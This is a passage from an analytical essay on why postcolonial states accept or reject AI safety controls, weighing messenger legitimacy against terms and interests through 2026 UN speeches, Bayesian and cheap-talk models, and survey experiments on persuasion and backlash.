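# Messenger legitimacy and the uptake of AI safety norms by postcolonial states

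## The question and why it is hard to answer

On 23 September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the United Nations Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pacing here means slowing the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models so that safety work can keep up. France had called the meeting, which was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the Council heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from the heads of two American companies that build such models, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario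 Amodei of Anthropic. All three asked for international rules or standards.

Dar did not reject the idea of pacing. Pakistan takes the calls to slow down seriously, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), a collection of statements from that week. *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026) reported the fear that a few would set the pace and hold everyone else back with restrictions, until the safety agenda became "a strategy of technological exclusion".

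Former colonies have made this kind of objection for decades, most famously about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep weapons that all other members renounce. A government may object to who is asking, such as American companies or a former imperial power, or it may object to the request itself, and would object just as much if a friend had made it. Those who want controls on AI should look for other messengers if the objection is to who is asking, but a new messenger with the same text will get the same answer if the objection is to the request. The question is how much of the reaction depends on who is asking, and how much on the terms, the costs and each state's own interests.

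### Messengers, legitimacy and denial

A messenger is the state, company, body or person that publicly champions a norm or a control. Messenger legitimacy is the audience's belief that the messenger is entitled to ask for the restraint and is not asking for its own gain. A messenger can meet one of these conditions without the other. An elected government may be entitled to speak on security and still stand to profit from the rule it proposes. A scientist with nothing to sell may seem disinterested, but listeners may still question his right to ask for restraint. Because legitimacy is a belief, it varies with the audience, so the same messenger can have it in Nairobi but not in Islamabad.

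Technology denial means withholding technology from states that lack it. People also use the phrase to allege that safety is a pretext for doing so. Withholding technology does not prove this allegation, since a supplier may refuse to sell a weapon's parts because it sincerely fears the weapon. Even a selfishly motivated refusal may make the world somewhat safer.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on the control of AI weapons, makes the case without relying on anybody's motives. It argues that rules triggered by compute, the computing power that goes into a model, hinder local developers and leave them dependent on services from rich countries. On this account, safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the global South. The strength of the argument depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold at the level of today's largest models would affect almost nobody outside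 the United States and China, at least for now, while a lower one would affect the local developers the paper has in mind.

A postcolonial state is one that became independent of colonial rule and whose diplomacy draws on that history. These states do not vote or talk as a bloc. In the same week as Dar's speech, Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to the minerals it needs, including cobalt. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa and the prime minister of Singapore had just signed an appeal, launched by Finland and Norway, for mandatory testing of the most capable models.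 India, Nigeria and Pakistan were not among the appeal's 22 signatories at its launch.

The category of postcolonial states also has unclear boundaries. Ireland's prime minister signed the appeal, and Ireland has as good a claim to a colonial past as many members of the group. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, attacked regulation for giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", a libertarian objection unrelated to Spanish colonial rule. The United States also began as colonies, though its diplomats seldom mention that history.

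### What the controls would restrict, and who holds the technology

Catastrophic-risk controls are rules meant to prevent mass harm from a technology. The AI harms that Amodei named to the Council were misuse, such as developing biological weapons, and loss of human control over the systems. Some proposed controls govern how companies build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. They include tests before release, outside evaluators, extra duties once a model crosses a capability threshold, and a pause in development. Other controls limit who may have the technology. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, traces how American limits spread from advanced chips bound for China, in October 2022, to other countries and then to model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The weights rule dates from January 2025, and the next administration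 moved to rescind it. In 2026 the US government nonetheless demanded a licence before Anthropic could supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Some proposals would make such limits a standing arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would work by restricting non-participating states' access to the most advanced chips.

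Very few countries have the AI models and computing capacity that these rules would cover. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia chip, and finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. An Epoch AI figure from May 2025 gives the United States about three-quarters of the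 performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch's database, with data to August 2026, shows almost no training of frontier models outside these two countries.

AI safety norms burden states unequally, which affects how to interpret a state's acceptance or rejection of them. A testing duty for frontier models places almost no burden on Kenya or Bangladesh today, because the companies that must run the tests are elsewhere. A limit on chips or model weights would burden both countries considerably, while the United States would mainly lose some sales.

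### The ladder of uptake

Uptake is the degree to which a state adopts a norm. From weakest to strongest, a state can speak in favour of the norm, sign an agreement that endorses it, write it into domestic law, and comply with it even when compliance harms its interests.

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but raising a subject is not yet a step onto the ladder. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on a low rung because nobody who signed it took on a duty with a deadline or gave anything up. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* calls on companies to develop safety protocols, on governments to coordinate standards, and on UN members to "explore creating" an international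 institution, all without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Signing a summit communiqué also belongs on the lower rungs, even when the host announces it warmly.

There is some evidence that states sign commitments most readily when those commitments constrain them least. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that in the long talks on autonomous weapons, states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments tended to fall as their capacity to use such weapons rose. If that pattern holds for frontier AI, signatures from many states without AI companies show rather little about what those states think of the messenger. Shallow commitments still have some value. The same essay points out that human rights norms began with wide membership and shallow obligations, in part by design.

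At the top of the ladder, a state that trains no frontier models might police the re-export of chips through its ports, at some cost to trade, or refuse a cheap foreign model that had failed a safety test. Governments can also skip the lower rungs, denouncing a rule at the United Nations while obeying it at home because their suppliers leave them no choice. Because speeches are partly for voters, a messenger's identity may matter more for speeches, at the bottom of the ladder, than for costly action at the top. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to check which rung each piece of evidence concerns.

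### Four things in one parcel

Suppose the United States asks Nigeria to stop certain chips from passing through Lagos to buyers on an American list. The Nigerian government receives four things at once.

Nigeria might object to an American request to limit trade in a technology for four different reasons. The request comes from a superpower with its own AI industry, and it covers a technology that Nigeria wants. The burden falls on Nigerian customs officers and importers, while American companies keep their lead. American officials also wrote the list of restricted goods without any Nigerian involvement.

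The authorship of a text is easily confused with the identity of the state promoting it, but the two can differ. A former colonial power may promote a text that every state helped to write, and a trusted neighbour may promote one drafted in Washington. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asking for shared authorship when she told the Assembly that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Most states have had little such opportunity. According to a 2024 UN count that Chesterman cites, the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

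The four variables could in principle vary independently, but in practice the states that hold the technology also tend to write the rules, ask others to follow them, and bear the lighter share of the burden. The variables are therefore collinear, meaning that they move together so closely that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them from past cases.

### Three answers that predict the same refusal

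There are three rival accounts of why a postcolonial state rejects a safety norm. The first is that the government distrusts the messenger and would accept the same text from someone else. The second is that the government objects to the rule itself, because it is unequal or because others drafted it, and would accept a fairer one from anyone. The third is that the government decides by weighing what it would gain and lose, and talks about colonialism to bargain or to please voters.

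The burden a norm places on a state matters to two of these accounts. It violates fair terms if it is heavier than the burden on other states, and it goes against the state's interests if it is heavy, even if every state carries the same burden.

Three imaginary governments, one for each account, would all refuse the Lagos request. They may well refuse in the same words, since a distrustful government would sincerely make the charge of technology denial and a calculating one would find it useful. An observer therefore can't tell from the refusal or the speech explaining it which government is which. Telling them apart requires changing some part of the package while keeping the rest the same.

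| Comparison | If identity decides | If terms decide | If interests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different messengers | The answer changes | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Same messenger, different terms | The answer stays the same | Fairer terms win assent | The answer changes only if the state's gains or losses change |
| Same rule, states with and without a colonial past | Postcolonial states object more | States that the rule treats alike object alike | Objections follow each state's stakes |

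Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the messenger by showing the same proposal to randomly chosen groups and changing only the name attached to it. But survey respondents are not foreign ministries, and they never have to comply. Diplomacy offers only rough equivalents. Altman asked the Council for common standards and incident reporting, requests that overlapped a good deal with the appeal Kenya and South Africa had signed two days earlier at the invitation of Finland and Norway. Nobody asked either country to sign a text of Altman's, so their responses to the two messengers cannot be compared. Pakistan's record is mild evidence against explanations based on the messenger's identity, since at least its worry about monopoly predates Altman and Amodei's addresses to the Council. Its defence minister had warned the Council a year earlier that AI must not become a "technological monopoly",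 as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reported.

Researchers can compare the effects of different terms when a messenger returns with a better offer, such as money, access to the technology or limits on its own conduct. But a better offer also changes how the audience sees the messenger. A power that restrains itself first sends a costly signal, one that an insincere messenger would be unwilling to send, and its audience may trust it more as a result. If a state then accepts the norm, the better terms, its changed view of the messenger, or both could explain why.

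The last comparison needs states that face a similar situation without the colonial grievance. One is France, once the centre of one of the largest empires. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models, and that states must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Dar similarly complained to the Council that decisions on AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Resentment of dependence evidently does not require a history of being colonised. President Donald Trump gave the bluntest refusal of the week, saying that the United States, the country with the most AI, "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control the technology.

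History may still matter for Pakistan and Nigeria. France has its own capital, engineers and AI companies, so it has less to fear from being shut out. A state with as much at stake as Nigeria but no history of colonial rule would be a better test than France, but such states are hard to find because colonial rule is part of the reason Nigeria has so much at stake.

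## How a listener weighs a warning from an interested party

Altman and Amodei, who addressed the Security Council in September 2026, both run companies that might gain from rules newcomers would struggle to meet. A careful diplomat with no grudge against Americans still has reason to discount what they say, because a company that wanted to shut out competitors could give the same speech as one that feared the technology.

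### One warning, two kinds of messenger

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The listener starts with a prior, the probability it gives to a claim before the evidence arrives. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases changes nothing, and the more the two likelihoods differ, the further the belief moves. For a warning about a danger that may or may not be grave, with the upright bar meaning "given", the rule is:

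P(grave | warning) = P(warning | grave) × P(grave) / [P(warning | grave) × P(grave) + P(warning | not grave) × P(not grave)]

Suppose the listener puts the chance that the danger is grave at 0.3. An honest messenger warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is grave and 0.2 if it is not, since honest people make mistakes too. A self-interested messenger would profit from the control it proposes, and warns with probability 0.9 either way. (These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.)

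If the listener is sure that the messenger is honest, the numerator of the formula is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the denominator is 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. The listener's belief that the danger is grave rises from 0.30 to about 0.66.

Now suppose the listener thinks it 80 per cent likely that the messenger is self-interested. The chance of hearing a warning when there is no grave danger is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. The listener's belief that the danger is grave rises only from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.802, or about 0.34. The listener would hear a warning nine times in ten if the danger were grave and about three times in four if it were not, so it learns very little from hearing one.

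The warning also changes what the listener thinks of the messenger. A self-interested messenger warns 90 per cent of the time and an honest one, on these numbers, 41 per cent of the time. A warning is therefore some evidence of self-interest, and it raises the listener's suspicion from 0.80 to about 0.90. If the same messenger then warns of an unrelated danger, which the listener also puts at 0.3, belief in that danger rises only to 0.32 and suspicion rises to 0.95. A government that has heard many warnings from one capital can end up giving them almost no weight, even if its reasoning is sound.

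How much suspicion rises depends on what the listener already believed about the danger. A government whose belief in the danger began at 0.7 would finish with a suspicion of 0.84, and one whose belief began at 0.1 would finish with a suspicion of 0.93. Kenya and Pakistan could hold the same opinion of American companies before a speech and different opinions after it, because their own scientists had told them different things about the danger.

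A second speaker helps less than one might expect. Two warnings bring the listener's belief to 0.35 if it assumes that Altman and Amodei share whatever motive they have, and to 0.38 if it thinks their motives are unrelated.

In this model, belief in the danger cannot fall below its starting value of 0.30. A warning lowers belief only when the listener thinks it is more likely if the danger is absent than if it is real. The most suspicious listener possible is certain that the messenger is self-interested and considers a warning equally likely either way, so belief stays at exactly 0.30. That listener should ignore the warning but has no grounds for concluding that the danger is a fiction, since people who profit from a claim sometimes profit from a true one.

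### What words alone can carry

Most real messengers fall between the honest and self-interested ones above, because they share some of the listener's interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what such a messenger can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and don't bind the speaker. In the model, a sender reports to a less-informed receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth, so the report is true but imprecise. The closer their interests, the more precise the report can be, as *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) summarises the result.

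In a standard example, the severity of a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the listener wants a control exactly as strict as the danger is severe. The messenger knows the severity and always wants a control 0.1 stricter. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the control it wants. The listener can't take exact figures at face value, because the messenger would then exaggerate. The messenger can credibly say only that the danger is "mild", meaning below 0.3, or "severe", meaning above it. The listener answers "mild" with a control of 0.15 and "severe" with one of 0.65, the middle of each range. A messenger that sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. At lower severities it prefers the answer to "mild", and at higher ones the answer to "severe", so it gains nothing by lying.

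A warning can have up to five grades if the gap between the two sides' wishes shrinks to 0.02, but the listener learns nothing from the warning if the gap is 0.25 or more.

In the two-word case, even an honest messenger has to use the same word for a danger of 0.95 as for a danger of 0.35, and has no stronger word that the listener would believe. An AI company may be able to persuade Pakistan that some danger exists but have no way, using words alone, to persuade it that the danger is extreme.

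MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a fully revealing equilibrium exists when speaker and listener have common interests, while in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all talk is equivalent to babbling. The interests of Pakistan and an American AI company fall somewhere between these extremes. Neither wants a stranger to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, but they are buyer and seller, and Pakistan may hope to compete with the company some day.

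Trager describes a result by the economist Marco Battaglini, in which a listener with more than one expert can learn the whole truth if the dispute has several dimensions, but never if it has only one. The result suggests that governments should hear from interested parties whose interests differ. That is a better reason to listen to both Washington and Beijing than the idea that one of them is neutral.

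*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) argues that a threat between governments conveys information even when making it does not itself harm the speaker. Other states adjust their policies to what they take the speaker's intentions to be, and speakers, knowing this, make threats only when they are sufficiently resolved. Something similar applies to warnings. In the worked example, the listener's presumption that the messenger was self-interested rose from 80 to 90 per cent merely because the messenger spoke. That loss of trust matters to a messenger that expects to need the listener's trust later, so its willingness to speak conveys a little more than the simple model allows.

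### Paying to be believed

The usual remedy for a credibility problem is a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will be punished, usually by voters, if they fail to follow through. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

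Fearon's reasoning about threats also applies to warnings, although an opponent can test a threat by defying it, while a warning about a catastrophe may go untested for decades. Even so, a self-interested messenger is unlikely to give up much over a danger it does not believe in.

In the model, suppose the messenger also restrains itself, for example by withholding an AI model it could have sold. An honest messenger does this with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 if the danger is grave and 0.2 if not. A self-interested one does it with probability 0.05 in either case. With suspicion still at 0.8, the listener would see this restraint with probability 0.22 if the danger were grave and 0.08 if it were not. Seeing it raises the listener's belief in the danger to about 0.54 and lowers suspicion from 0.80 to about 0.33.

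This result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a self-interested messenger would restrain itself. If the listener puts that probability at one half, belief reaches only 0.36 and suspicion rises slightly, to 0.83. An observer in Lagos could easily hold that view. A pause that everyone has to join would preserve a leading company's advantage, so restraint might not hurt its interests at all.

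The option of costly restraint also makes messengers who don't take it less credible. If honest messengers always back their warnings with restraint, a listener who hears a warning without it will be certain that the messenger is self-interested, and the listener's belief in the warning will stay at 0.30. Real listeners should not be that certain. An honest company may decline to stop alone because it expects its rivals to overtake it, and that expectation is a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everybody.

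*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two mechanisms to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are ones a signaller pays now and can offset later if it keeps its word. A government that commits itself to staffing an inspectorate for its own AI companies takes on instalment costs. A company takes on something close to a reducible cost if it builds a data centre in Nairobi before Washington has agreed to let it sell its best models there, since it recovers the money only if Kenya gets the access it was promised.

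Quek tested all four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that its signal cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The setting was deliberately artificial, with nameless countries and no history between them, so the results don't show how Indonesians would read an American gesture. They suggest, though, that a small sacrifice may not make a messenger more credible.

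An unexpected statement can sometimes persuade a listener in the way a sacrifice by the speaker would. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, treat persuasion as the product of how unexpected a message is from its source and how reliable the audience thinks the source is. They played excerpts of speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump to American Republicans and Democrats, and compared the effect with that of an actor reading the same words. In nearly all cases the words accounted for most of the change in belief. The speaker's identity mattered only when a president spoke against his party's line to his own supporters, where it accounted for 44 to 60 per cent of the change. Because the two factors multiply, surprise has little effect unless the audience already has some trust in the speaker. An American company that unexpectedly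 asked for limits on itself might therefore persuade Americans who already liked it but not Pakistan's government.

### Where backlash comes from

Backlash occurs when a messenger's request moves the listener away from what was asked. Governments do sometimes become more resistant when a powerful state presses them, but a warning that can only raise belief in the danger does not seem able to cause this.

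A warning can lower a listener's belief in a danger if the listener thinks the messenger is more likely to warn when the danger is not grave. Suppose the listener puts the probability of grave danger at 0.30, and thinks the messenger warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is grave and 0.9 when it is not. Hearing the warning lowers the listener's belief to 0.22. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) has the same condition in its model of accusations, which backfire only with listeners who think the source is wrong more often than right. This is a strong assumption to make about any source. It fits a rival that hides real hazards for its own use and invents others to frighten competitors, but hardly fits a company that would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was grave.

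The other way needs no such belief. The listener holds a second opinion, about the proposed control, alongside its opinion about the danger. It asks whether the messenger designed the control to exclude it. Suppose a self-interested messenger would propose an excluding control with probability 0.8 and an honest one with probability 0.1, perhaps out of carelessness. The listener's belief that the control is exclusionary then moves with its suspicion of the messenger:

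| What the listener has seen | Danger is grave | Messenger is self-interested | Control is meant to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| A warning | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| A warning with costly restraint | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A bare warning makes the listener think both danger and exclusion more likely, but its belief about exclusion rises more. The listener can weigh protection against exclusion by multiplying each belief by what is at stake. If the harm from exclusion would exceed about 54 per cent of the benefit of protection, the warning makes the listener less willing to accept the control, even though it now thinks the danger more likely. This backlash does not require any error by the listener. Pakistan was in much this position, since it took the calls to slow down seriously while fearing exclusion.

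The distinction affects what a messenger should do next. More evidence about the danger, such as test results or a report by independent scientists, may change the first column a lot and the last not at all. A guarantee of access would do the reverse. The distinction also matters for survey design, since a question about support for a control mixes the two beliefs together.

Reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it, is one way in which the belief about the control goes wrong (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who were told it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who were told it came from their own government. With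 a Palestinian plan, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both gave lower ratings if they thought the other side had written it. Arabs and Jewish hawks judged a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government to be bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

Some of this is reasonable. A negotiator who can't tell what a clause will do may reasonably guess that an opponent would offer it only if the opponent stood to gain. It is a mistake, though, for a listener who can understand the terms to judge them only by who wrote them, or to assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt its own, since a ban on engineered pathogens, for example, helps both. The people in these studies were also parties to a bitter territorial conflict, a much sharper rivalry than the one between Kenya and an American software company.

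Maoz and colleagues also looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them. If they do, objections to the messenger and objections to the terms are not fully separate. The same "capability threshold" may look like a safety limit when Finland proposes it and like a cap on other countries' development when Washington does.

### Believing the messenger and accepting its right to ask

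The model covers only one part of messenger legitimacy, whether the messenger is asking for its own gain, and leaves out whether the messenger is entitled to ask. A government could be certain that a danger is grave and that the Americans are sincere, and still hold that five American companies and their government have no right to write the rules for everyone.

Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed. The belief may come from the substance of the rule, or from the procedure or source that produced it. Hurd distinguishes legitimacy from two other reasons for obeying, fear of punishment and self-interest, and each should produce different behavior. When actors obey from fear, the enforcer spends heavily on surveillance and compliance drops when nobody is looking. When they obey from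 self-interest, they keep recalculating and leave when a better option appears. When they see a rule as legitimate, they follow it out of habit, and breaking it takes special thought. If Nigerian customs officers stopped restricted chips only while American inspectors were in the port, that would count as obedience from fear, even if both governments attributed it to shared values.

Hurd also argues that a state that has accepted a rule as right has changed its idea of what its interests are, so it no longer sees a conflict between them and the rule. This complicates the search for the highest level of uptake. Looking for legitimacy only where states obey rules against their own interests may miss the most successful norms, because following them may look from outside like ordinary self-interest.

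Self-restraint is a costly signal that probably gives a messenger only part of the entitlement to ask others to follow a rule. It shows that the messenger means what it says, and a state that keeps a rule has a better claim to ask others to keep it, but it doesn't give other states a say in writing the rule.

### Whether foreign ministries think this way

Foreign ministry officials do not multiply 0.9 by 0.3, but the serious objection is that governments do not behave even roughly as if they did. Hurd treats a state as a single actor that can "feel" that a rule is legitimate, and admits that this assumption is contentious. Fearon concedes in his abstract that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply in every real case.

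Experiments give the objection some support. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2020) disputes the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is self-evident, since people tend to accept information that fits their existing beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with more at stake were more willing to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were as likely to back down without the signal as with it. Groups may be worse than individuals at responding to new information. In a large experiment by Kertzer and others, groups formed higher first estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then revised them less when new information came in. If ministries resemble those groups, a first impression formed in the 1970s could outlast a good deal of later restraint.

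The best reply is that ministries don't need the arithmetic, because their files record what a given capital has warned of before and how it turned out. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, trust in a source equals the share of its past signals that proved correct. A desk officer who keeps a rough tally of that kind will behave much like a Bayesian.

The worked example suggests that a simple tally of right and wrong warnings can mislead, though. When a warning turns out to be right, suspicion stays at 0.80, because both honest and self-interested messengers would have given it. When a warning turns out to be false, suspicion rises to 0.95. The American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion are the obvious example in many states' records. When there is no danger and a messenger stays silent even though an alarm would have benefited it, suspicion falls to 0.33, the same level as after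 restraint against its own interests. But diplomats seldom record the alarms that a foreign government chose not to raise, so a tally would usually miss this evidence.

Warnings about catastrophic dangers also have little track record. If no one has used an AI model to cause mass deaths, the controls may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and the officer in Islamabad can't tell which. Governments then have to judge an AI company by its home government's record on other issues, such as nuclear talks or vaccine patents.

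## What experiments show about the identity of the messenger

A government's record on one issue can reduce its credibility on another, and survey experiments can measure by how much. The most direct evidence of this kind from postcolonial states concerns war crimes, so any conclusion about AI drawn from it is an extrapolation.

### The same accusation from two accusers

In October 2024 Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, about 1,700 in each country. Every respondent read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some read nothing more. Others also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and the rest read that the International Criminal Court had made the same accusation. All then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

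Most respondents already believed the charge, and those who read no accusation gave an average answer of 68.7. The American accusation left respondents slightly less convinced, lowering the average by 2.1 points (standard error 0.8), a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The Court's accusation lowered it by 0.3 points, which is no detectable change.

Two points out of a hundred is a small difference; in the same data, women rated Russian guilt 7.7 points higher than comparable men did. The American accusation also did not clearly change what people wanted their governments to do. In Chaudoin and Lim's regressions, support for sanctions on Russia and for aid to Ukraine fell by only about 0.02 on a five-point scale, well within the range of chance, although they write that the accusation reduced support for sanctions. The Court's accusation raised support by 0.02 to 0.07 points. The difference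 between the two accusers was detectable for military and non-military aid, but not for sanctions.

The averages combine shifts in opposite directions. Before the experiment, Chaudoin and Lim asked respondents how likely it was that Russia had broken the laws of war and how much they trusted each accuser. People who trusted the Court but doubted Russia's guilt moved 2.8 points towards the Court's accusation, while people who distrusted the Court but already thought Russia guilty moved 3.0 points away from it. The 2.8-point shift is fragile because it falls to 1.9 points, and could easily be chance, when high and low trust are divided at one median for all four countries instead of at each country's own median.

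The American accusation lowered belief in Russia's guilt in every group, whatever its prior views of Russia and the United States. The drop was largest, at 4.4 points, among people who distrusted the United States and already thought Russia guilty. Belief barely changed among people who trusted the United States and doubted Russia's guilt, who should have been the easiest to persuade. Some respondents may think the United States is wrong more often than right, which is the condition for backlash in Chaudoin and Lim's model. Others may have answered to show disagreement with an American statement, without changing their minds about Bucha.

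The accusation also changed how much people trusted the accuser. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and trust in the Court rose by about 1.8. A Bayesian listener would become more suspicious of an interested party that made a self-serving claim. The Court's gain is more surprising because it also appeared among people who doubted the charge, though the effect there was too small to be certain. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that respondents assumed a court's accusation followed an investigation with evidence and a procedure, but did not assume this about a government's.

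If that is right, changing the name on the message also changed what people assumed about the evidence. The experiment measures the total effect of the name, so it cannot separate dislike of Americans from respect for a process. The difference matters for AI because dislike of Americans would apply to any American institution, while respect for a process might extend to an American laboratory that let outsiders check its tests.

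Some respondents may also not have noticed who made the accusation. When Chaudoin and Lim asked them afterwards, offering three possible answers, only 57% chose correctly, and many picked the Ukrainian government. The effect on people who did notice is probably larger than the average effect. The survey also predates the American election of November 2024, and Chaudoin and Lim cite later polls showing that opinions of the United States have worsened since.

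Respondents in all four countries trusted the Court more than the United States, although only South Africa has joined it. Trust in the United States varied far more between countries than trust in the Court, from 36 out of 100 in Turkey to 68 in India. Turkey was never a colony and is the successor to an empire, while Indian diplomacy draws heavily on the memory of British rule. A history of colonial rule therefore did not predict distrust of the United States in this sample, though four countries are too few to settle the matter and the United States colonised none of them.

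Perceived hypocrisy predicted trust in the United States better, though still weakly. Respondents who were certain that the United States had recently broken the laws of war trusted it about 21 points less than those who were certain it had not. This is a correlation. Differences in age, sex, education, income and voting account for a little of it, and people who dislike the United States for other reasons may be quicker to believe that it commits war crimes.

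Two other experiments that Chaudoin and Lim describe suggest that both the kind of message and its source matter. Daniel Mattingly and James Sundquist found that positive Chinese messages persuaded Indian respondents, but Chinese attacks on the United States backfired. In Pakistan, Gulnaz Anjum, Adam Chilton and Zahid Usman found that a United Nations endorsement increased support for women's rights more among people who trusted the UN. Their experiment is closer to the AI case than the one on war crimes because it concerned a norm for Pakistanis themselves to adopt.

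### When the messenger breaks its own rule

Governments that ask others for restraint are often told to show it themselves first. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities*, tested how people respond to a norm when they learn that a leading power violates it. In July 2019 he recruited 1,313 Indians through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group read a general paragraph about minorities around the world. Another read about discrimination against minorities in the United States, without any direct criticism. Respondents then answered questions about minorities in India.

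Reading about American discrimination made Indian respondents less concerned about discrimination at home. The share who thought there was a lot of discrimination in India fell from 65.7% to 56.6%. The share who thought discrimination against ethnic or religious minorities there should be illegal fell 6.8 points, from 79% to 72.2%. For comparison, Hindus were 9.2 points less likely than non-Hindus to want such discrimination to be illegal.

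In an earlier study in China, Gruffydd-Jones found the reverse. Nearly the same text made Chinese respondents more concerned about discrimination in China, by roughly 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Only 41% of the Chinese sample said they liked the United States, against 85% of the Indian sample, but hostility to the United States does not seem to explain the different results. If it did, Indians who disliked the United States would also have become more critical of India after reading about American failings, and they did not.

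Gruffydd-Jones's preferred explanation is that the norm was already more familiar in India than in China. Chinese media seldom discuss minority rights critically, so any news on the subject may prompt people to think about it. In India the subject was already part of daily politics, and the governing party had just won an election on a platform that included a contentious citizenship bill. He tested this explanation in Britain. In March 2020 the American text raised concern about discrimination at home by 5.7 points, much as in China. In September 2020, after the murder of George Floyd had made race a leading topic, and with an added prompt about discrimination in Britain, the text had no effect on average, because left-leaning respondents became more concerned and conservatives less. The British results support the explanation but do not prove it, since the samples were small (426 and 455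 respondents) and both the political context and the prompt had changed.

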